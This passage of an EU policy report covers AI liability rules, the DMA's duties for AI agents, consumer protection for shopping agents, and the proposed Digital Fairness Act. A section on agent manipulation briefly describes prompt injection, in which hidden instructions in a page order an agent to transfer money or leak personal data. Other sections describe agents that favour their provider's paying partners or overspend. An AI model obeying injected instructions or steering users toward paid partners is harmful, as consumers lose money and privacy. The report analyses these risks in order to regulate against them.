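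In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, which an annex would have listed. Buiten and colleagues object that risk depends on where and how people use a system, and that the outcome of cases would depend on whether a device counted as "AI" or "high-risk". Sectoral laws already cover many dangerous uses, such as cars and medical devices, so a general regime would add little if few others remain.

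The objection to a list of high-risk AI systems is weaker now that the AI Act contains one. But that list would be a strange basis for strict liability, because lawmakers wrote it to decide which systems need safeguards, including against threats to fundamental rights. It includes hiring tools, which reject most applicants even when they work perfectly. A rule that made operators pay without fault would first have to define which rejections count as harm.

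CERRE's researchers want the EU to harmonise liability rules mainly where it already has common safety rules. National differences let countries learn from one another and keep each legal system coherent, but they also make a victim's chances of compensation depend on where the accident happens. French law makes the "keeper" of an object strictly liable for harm in which it played an active role, while German law usually requires fault. Someone injured by a delivery robot could therefore have a much easier case in Strasbourg than across the Rhine in Kehl, Germany. Some French scholars argue, however, that nobody can be the keeper of a system they can't control.

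### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed revising the PLD and adding an AI Liability Directive (AILD). The AILD would have helped victims bring fault-based claims under national law against the provider of an AI system or the organisation using it, but it would not have created strict liability.

A victim with a plausible claim could have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system. If the defendant refused, the court could have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

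The AILD would also have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did or failed to do. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, to rely on this presumption, claimants would have had to prove the defendant's fault, unless the court presumed it. They would also have had to show that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, and that the output led to the harm.

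Suppose a hospital ignores the instructions for a patient-monitoring system, the system raises no alarm, and a patient suffers brain damage. The patient would have to prove that the hospital ignored the instructions and that a timely alarm would have prevented the injury. If ignoring the instructions could plausibly have stopped the alarm from sounding, the court would presume that it did, unless the hospital proved otherwise.

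This does not fully reverse the burden of proof, as the Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that works on AI risks, pointed out. A full reversal would require the hospital to disprove the conditions for liability, including its own fault. The think tank cep considered the presumption appropriate because AI systems are complex and opaque, and thought its conditions would deter thoughtless claims. But it criticised an exception for high-risk systems, under which the presumption would not apply if the claimant already had access to enough evidence and expertise. It was unclear how much was enough, and a defendant might struggle to prove what the claimant could obtain.

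Three CERRE authors, Buiten, De Streel and Peitz (2023), assessed both proposals in *The law and economics of AI liability*, an academic article based on their 2021 paper. They ask which rules would minimise the costs of harm from AI. The AILD's approach resembles one option in the 2021 paper, fault-based liability with a presumption of fault or causation. They wrote then that victims might prefer this even to strict liability, because victims may still have to prove causation under strict liability. But the AILD would have applied across all sectors, and in 2021 they questioned the need for such a broad regime.

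The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the AILD, because it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the Council. It completed the withdrawal in October 2025, which left the revised PLD as the EU's main law on compensation for harm from AI.

### What the revised Product Liability Directive covers

The revised PLD, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs older products, so for some years a victim's rights will depend on when the product went on sale.

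The new directive follows much of what Buiten and colleagues recommended. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or through the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. Producers can be liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates, missing security updates or continued learning, as long as they still control the product. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original producer's control takes on the producer's liability.

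Victims who show that their claim is plausible can also ask a court to order the producer to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the producer fails to comply, if the product breached mandatory safety requirements designed to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link once the victim shows that it is likely. The producer can try to rebut the presumption.

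The robot vacuum's owner could ask for the device's logs and the producer's test results. If these left the cause unclear, an expert's opinion that the software had probably misread the heater might be enough. The owner would still have to pay for the expert, at least at first.

The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. Companies can't claim under it, and it excludes property used only for business. It also doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves. It therefore doesn't help someone wrongly rejected by a hiring tool, or settle who pays when an AI agent buys the wrong product.

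It also targets producers and others in the supply chain, not operators. If a hospital misuses a sound product, the patient must rely on national law without the help the AILD would have provided. The same is true of a job applicant who suspects that an employer's software discriminates by age. EU employment law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, but finding those facts may require data that only the employer or the software's maker has.

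### Is the revised directive enough?

People who consider the revised PLD sufficient can argue that it puts liability on the firms with the most control over AI and already makes proof easier. Wagner (2022), a law professor in Berlin, favours tightening liability for producers but not for users or operators, and considers the PLD reform by far the more important of the two proposals. A second set of rules for AI alone would also create disputes about which law applies. This case is strong for physical injuries from defective products. But the PLD offers little or nothing for discrimination and operators' mistakes, so its presumptions can't make up for the loss of the AILD.

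Others want the EU to go further. The Future of Life Institute (2022) called for strict liability for high-risk and general-purpose AI, and for a reversed burden of proof in fault-based claims over other systems. It also wanted the law to specify which immaterial and societal harms it covers. In July 2025, five months after the Commission announced the AILD's withdrawal, a study for the European Parliament also recommended strict liability for high-risk systems.

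Supporters of strict liability can point out that the PLD is less strict than it sounds. A victim doesn't have to prove carelessness but does have to establish a defect, though a presumption can help. For an AI system, that may mean showing that better programming would have avoided the accident, which is close to showing that the programmers were at fault. A rule that required only proof that the system caused the harm would avoid the dispute over programming, and probably some of the cost of expert evidence.

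The choice between these positions depends largely on whether victims can prove defect and causation in practice. If they usually can, the revised PLD already gives producers most of the incentive they need, and strict liability would mainly shift the remaining risk from victims to firms. Otherwise, firms will skip worthwhile tests, like the one in the invented example.

Court records will provide some of the evidence. The directive requires member states to publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, and the Commission must review how the law is working by December 2030. The published judgments won't include settlements, cases that end in a lower court or claims victims never bring because an expert would cost more than they could win. Researchers would also need data from insurers and lawyers on how often victims obtain useful evidence, what it costs and how many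 give up. Comparing similar injuries from AI and ordinary products would show whether AI is the obstacle or whether product liability claims are hard to win in general.

The results should also show which remedy would help. If most claims fail because victims can't prove a defect, strict liability would remove that obstacle. If they fail because nobody can establish what caused the harm, strict liability alone would change little, and a stronger presumption of causation would help more.

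## Platform rules and consumer law for AI agents

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires gatekeepers, such as the companies behind the main phone operating systems, to give rivals fair access and users a real choice. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online intermediaries over illegal content and bans online platforms from manipulating users through interface design. Neither law mentions AI agents, but an agent that shops or books travel depends on phones, browsers and marketplaces that they already regulate.

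### How agents could weaken or strengthen gatekeepers

Bostoen and Krämer's *AI Agents and Ecosystems Contestability* (2024) uses the example of a phone without apps, a concept Deutsche Telekom has presented. The user asks for something, and an AI agent decides which company's service to use. Whoever controls the agent can then steer customers, a power that now lies with app stores, search engines and operating systems. Bostoen and Krämer see this shift as a rare opening for new companies. Most of today's gatekeepers grew through such an opening, starting in a niche and expanding with a new market.

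A newcomer to the market for AI agents needs AI models, chips that can run them on a phone, cloud computing, access to the phone's hardware and software, and access to other companies' services. Gatekeepers control or have a stake in many of these, so agents could give them another layer of control instead of displacing them.

In *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, Bostoen and Krämer (2025) examine the risk that a gatekeeper might shut out rival agents and the risk that a successful agent might become a gatekeeper itself. They consider the first more immediate.

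Suppose someone sees a sweater on a billboard and asks an agent to buy it and have it delivered when they are at home. The agent needs access to the phone's camera, a shopping app or browser, a means of payment and the user's calendar. A phone maker with its own agent could give it access to all four and give rival agents less. App companies may also resist giving agents access. A food delivery service, for example, loses customer loyalty if people ask an agent for a pizza and don't care who delivers it.

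An agent that became dominant could favour its owner's other services. When a search engine does this, users can still see the other results and click on a lower one, but an agent may choose without showing any alternatives. The risk is greatest when the agent is free, because its provider has to earn money from someone else, perhaps the shops it sends customers to. Users might also find it hard to leave an agent that has learned their preferences over many years.

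### Which DMA duties already apply

The DMA covers ten types of "core platform service", and its duties apply once the Commission has designated a company as a gatekeeper for one of them. It has already done so for iOS, Android and Windows, so several duties that protect rival agents need no new law. Duties on an agent itself depend on whether the Commission designates it, and under which service type. Bostoen and Krämer think "virtual assistant" fits best. The definition covers software that processes "demands, tasks or questions", although lawmakers were mainly thinking of voice assistants such as Alexa.

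| Duty | Meaning for AI agents | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstallation | Users can remove a pre-installed agent unless it is essential | Designated operating system |
| Interoperability | Rival agents get the same access to the device's features as the gatekeeper's own agent | Designated operating system |
| Choice screen | Users choose which agent to use | Designated operating system whose own agent is also designated as a virtual assistant, browser or search engine |
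| Data portability | Users can take their data to a rival | Designated agent |
| No self-preferencing | The agent can't rank its owner's products above others without good reason | Agent designated as a virtual assistant or search engine |

Gatekeepers could use the exception for essential software to stop users from removing their AI agents. Bostoen and Krämer expect agents to become so closely integrated with operating systems that separating them may be impossible, and a gatekeeper could then argue that its agent is essential. Equal access for rivals would then matter more, but it would also be harder to provide. It would let more companies' software read messages and make payments, so regulators would have to decide which security checks a gatekeeper may demand.

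The DMA has another gap in how it counts business users, which helps determine whether a company is a gatekeeper. For virtual assistants, an annex counts developers who make their apps accessible through the assistant. But an agent can order from thousands of ordinary websites whose owners have done nothing to make them accessible, so a powerful agent might have hardly any business users under this count. Bostoen and Krämer want the Commission to amend the annex, which it can do without a new law. They also want lawmakers to adapt the definition of a virtual assistant over time, since an agent may eventually act on needs it has inferred instead of on a request.

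They recommend two changes to gatekeepers' duties under the DMA. Gatekeepers that run search engines must already share search and click data with rivals, and this duty should extend to virtual assistants. The DMA should also stop gatekeepers from forcing business users to integrate the gatekeepers' own virtual assistants, as it already does for some other services. A possible third change would require fair terms of access to cloud computing. Otherwise, they find the DMA "surprisingly ready".

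Sharing the data would be the most sensitive of these changes. A request to an agent can reveal far more than a few search terms, especially if the agent draws on the user's email and calendar, and such data would be harder to anonymise. The benefit to competition would have to justify the risk to privacy.

### The case against extending the DMA

One argument against new duties is that the market for agents may never resemble the market for search. A search engine improves as people click on its results, so the leader tends to stay ahead. Some scholars argue that this effect is weak in generative AI, because models are trained in advance and don't learn from each user. Bostoen and Krämer cite work on this question by the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright. If the effect is weak, several agents may compete for a long time, and early regulation could mainly discourage investment. Mario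 Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness renewed concern about the cost of precautionary rules, although it also called for effective enforcement of the DMA.

Scholars once gave a similar warning about voice assistants, predicting that they would become "gatekeepers for consumption", but Bostoen and Krämer acknowledge that this didn't happen.

They reply that agents differ from earlier AI assistants because they remember their users and because developers use feedback to improve them. An agent with more users may therefore get better faster, although the benefit of extra data probably shrinks once a company has a lot of it.

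The objection is strong against new duties for agents, whose market power has only been forecast, but much weaker against opening up phone operating systems, where the gatekeepers already exist. Bostoen and Krämer's main proposals for agents would also do little harm if their forecast proved wrong, because the new duties would apply only after the Commission had designated an agent provider as a gatekeeper.

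### Consumer law without a person at the screen

Consumers can lose money through an AI agent even if many companies compete to provide agents. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Busch (2026), a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, asks whether consumer law can protect consumers. The paper builds on a CERRE discussion held in May 2026.

Lawmakers wrote EU consumer law for people who read a screen and click on it. An online shop must make sure that customers explicitly acknowledge their obligation to pay, usually by pressing a "buy now" button. A newer rule requires a button for withdrawing from the contract. Some AI agents use websites as a person would and can press both buttons, but others exchange data directly with the shop's software and never encounter them. The shop then can't comply with the rule as written, and it's unclear whether the agent can acknowledge the obligation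 to pay for its user or whether the user must confirm it separately.

Agents could make other rules work better, such as the EU laws that require sellers to provide long lists of information. These lists tend to overwhelm people, but an agent can read them in full, compare them with reviews and product tests, and pick out what matters to its user. Busch therefore suggests that sellers may need to give agents more information than they give people, in a form that software can read.

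Busch's main idea for replacing the buttons is "compliance by protocol". Agents and shops communicate through shared technical standards, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which could include the legal requirements as mandatory steps. For example, a shop's software might be unable to complete a sale until it had sent the full price and received a valid confirmation. A "withdrawal API", a standard way for software to cancel a contract, could replace the withdrawal button.

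This would make compliance largely automatic, and small shops wouldn't each have to work out how the law applies to agents. But a protocol can more easily check that a shop has sent a price or product description than whether the description is true, so authorities would still have to investigate dishonest sellers. They would also need a say in the protocols, because the companies that design them may have their own agents or shops to promote. Busch would delay detailed rules until it is clearer which protocols will prevail.

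### Whose side the agent is on

A company that provides an agent may also sell products or take money from sellers. Its agent might then recommend a €120 pair of headphones from a paying partner even though an equally good pair costs €90 elsewhere. The DMA's ban on self-preferencing would help only if the company were a designated gatekeeper. Busch suggests that all agent providers may need a duty of "loyalty by design" and a duty to disclose commercial relationships that could influence their agents.

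The duty of loyalty seems more important than disclosure. People use an agent partly to avoid studying each purchase, so many won't read a notice about its provider's business partners. A duty of loyalty would still protect them, provided authorities could test the agent's choices. For example, they could give it the same request with and without a partner's product among the options.

An agent with data on someone's purchases, emails and habits could also exploit their weaknesses. Some existing rules on how sellers rank products probably apply to agents. The DSA's rules on recommendations are less certain to apply, because an agent may not count as an online platform. The AI Act bans some forms of manipulation, but Busch considers the wording vague and notes that nobody has yet tested it on shopping agents.

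Agents can also be manipulated. They may be less susceptible than people to countdown timers or to buttons that make users feel guilty for refusing an offer. Busch treats this as plausible but unproven, since research on whether language models share human biases is inconclusive. Agents also have weaknesses that people lack. A seller can alter a product photo in ways that people wouldn't notice but that change what the agent recognises. In a "prompt injection" attack, someone hides instructions, such as an order to transfer money or reveal personal data, in material the agent reads. EU law has detailed rules against manipulating consumers but no provision that specifically protects their agents.

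Busch suggests "circuit breakers" as one safeguard. An agent that normally buys things by itself might have to ask its user again before spending more than a set amount or buying certain kinds of product. The limit should also apply to total spending over a period. Otherwise, an agent with a €200 limit could spend €750 in five orders of €150 without asking. Requests for confirmation also have to be rare enough that people pay attention to them.

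Busch would also adapt the rules to the kind of agent. Lighter rules may be enough if the user confirms every purchase, while an agent that acts alone needs stronger safeguards in its design. An agent built into a marketplace may favour that marketplace, an independent agent may deal with dozens of sellers in different places, and an agent built into a phone may become the phone owner's only route to the market. The same rules for all three could be too lenient on the phone maker and too strict on the independent company.

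### Who bears an agent's mistakes

An agent may buy the wrong product, exceed its spending limit or send money to a fraudster after a prompt injection. Busch finds little in EU consumer law about how the user, the agent's provider and the seller should share the loss. Legal scholars have tried to apply the rules for human agents, under which a representative acting with a person's authority can bind that person. The Product Liability Directive is of limited help because it doesn't cover purely financial loss.

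Existing rights would solve some of these problems. If an agent orders the wrong printer cartridge, its user can usually return it within the 14-day withdrawal period for online purchases. But that right doesn't cover a hotel booking for particular dates, so the user might have to pay for a room on the wrong weekend. In cases of fraud, EU payment law protects customers against unauthorised payments, but a bank might argue that a customer who gave an agent access to an account had authorised what it did. Busch asks whether these payment rules, and those on defective digital content, protect users well enough.

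Busch doesn't propose a general answer. A reasonable starting point would be to make the party that could most easily have prevented the mistake pay for it. The provider would pay if its agent ignored a spending limit or misread a date, and the user would pay for giving it the wrong date. A seller who hid instructions for agents on its website should bear the whole loss. If an unknown attacker hid them, the provider would pay, because it is better placed than the user to detect such attacks and insure against them. The provider would need to keep records of what the user asked for and what the agent did, since nobody could tell these cases apart without them.

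### Acting now or waiting

Busch recognises that early rules might not suit a technology that is still changing, but considers delay the greater danger because harmful practices and powerful companies might become established first. Companies are quickly moving from experiments with shopping agents to large-scale use, and are already building the protocols and payment systems. The EU adopted the DSA and DMA only after large platforms had become entrenched, which made intervention difficult and costly.

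Waiting also creates problems for business. Some companies may keep their agents out of the EU because they can't tell whether the contracts those agents make are valid. Others may launch anyway and leave people who use agents with less protection than people who shop for themselves.

The case for waiting is that nobody knows how people will use agents or which protocols will survive. Busch cites estimates that agents could handle 10% to 20% of online purchases by 2030, but such forecasts are uncertain. Rules based on today's protocols could become outdated, like the EU's old definition of a communications service, which left out internet calls. Regulators can also prepare for a problem that never arrives, as happened with voice assistants.

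Busch proposes that the Commission first explain how existing law applies to agents, and that lawmakers fill the most serious gaps, which concern the validity of contracts, consent to payment and the manipulation of agents. Detailed rules for protocols would come later. This order makes sense because businesses and consumers need to know whether a contract is valid whichever protocol succeeds.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

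The European Commission has since proposed rules for agents in its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November. The act would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to Dolejš's article in the Czech trade press, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, Articles 26 and 27 cover automated systems that conclude contracts for consumers. The definition of these systems doesn't depend on the AI Act's definition of AI, so it may include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. It also covers systems whose users approve every purchase.

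Before using an agent for the first time, consumers would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain contracts or none. They could set criteria such as a maximum price and change their choice at any time. Before a consumer approved a contract, the agent would have to state the price, the seller's identity and other basic information.

These rules give consumers more control, but they are weaker than Busch's circuit breakers. Under Busch's idea, the law could require confirmation for expensive purchases, whereas the proposal would let consumers turn confirmation off entirely. People in a hurry may do that when they first set up an agent and never revisit the settings. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness, But Still Want Users To Do the Work*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the digital rights organisation EDRi, criticises the proposal as a whole for leaving too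 much responsibility with users. The criticism fits the agent settings well. A sensible compromise would require confirmation above a default amount that consumers could raise but not remove.

Dolejš reports that Busch, whose research the Commission's impact assessment cites, calls the agent rules the most innovative part of the proposal. The rules include a duty to provide information, which aims to prevent agents from becoming "double agents". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would adequately protect people who use agents.

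The proposal would also extend the DSA's ban on manipulative design from online platforms to every trader with an online interface. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) quotes a ban on interfaces likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise distort their economic behaviour. A court might find that a website that tricks an agent distorts the consumer's economic behaviour, since the consumer ends up with an unwanted purchase. But the wording refers to consumers, so a seller could argue that it had deceived only software. Lawmakers could settle this by mentioning systems that act for consumers.

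Ten manipulative designs, including false impressions of scarcity, would be illegal in all circumstances, and the Commission could add others without a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but want it to cover the whole list of banned practices, including offline ones. Users would also be able to switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). For some large cross-border infringements, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

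The Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force. Even that is short, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, because so many companies would have to redesign their websites. In the meantime, the Commission could take Busch's first step by updating its guidance on the Consumer Rights Directive, which the proposal would leave in place. The guidance could explain when an agent's confirmation counts as its user's, so that shops don't have to wait for the new law to find out.
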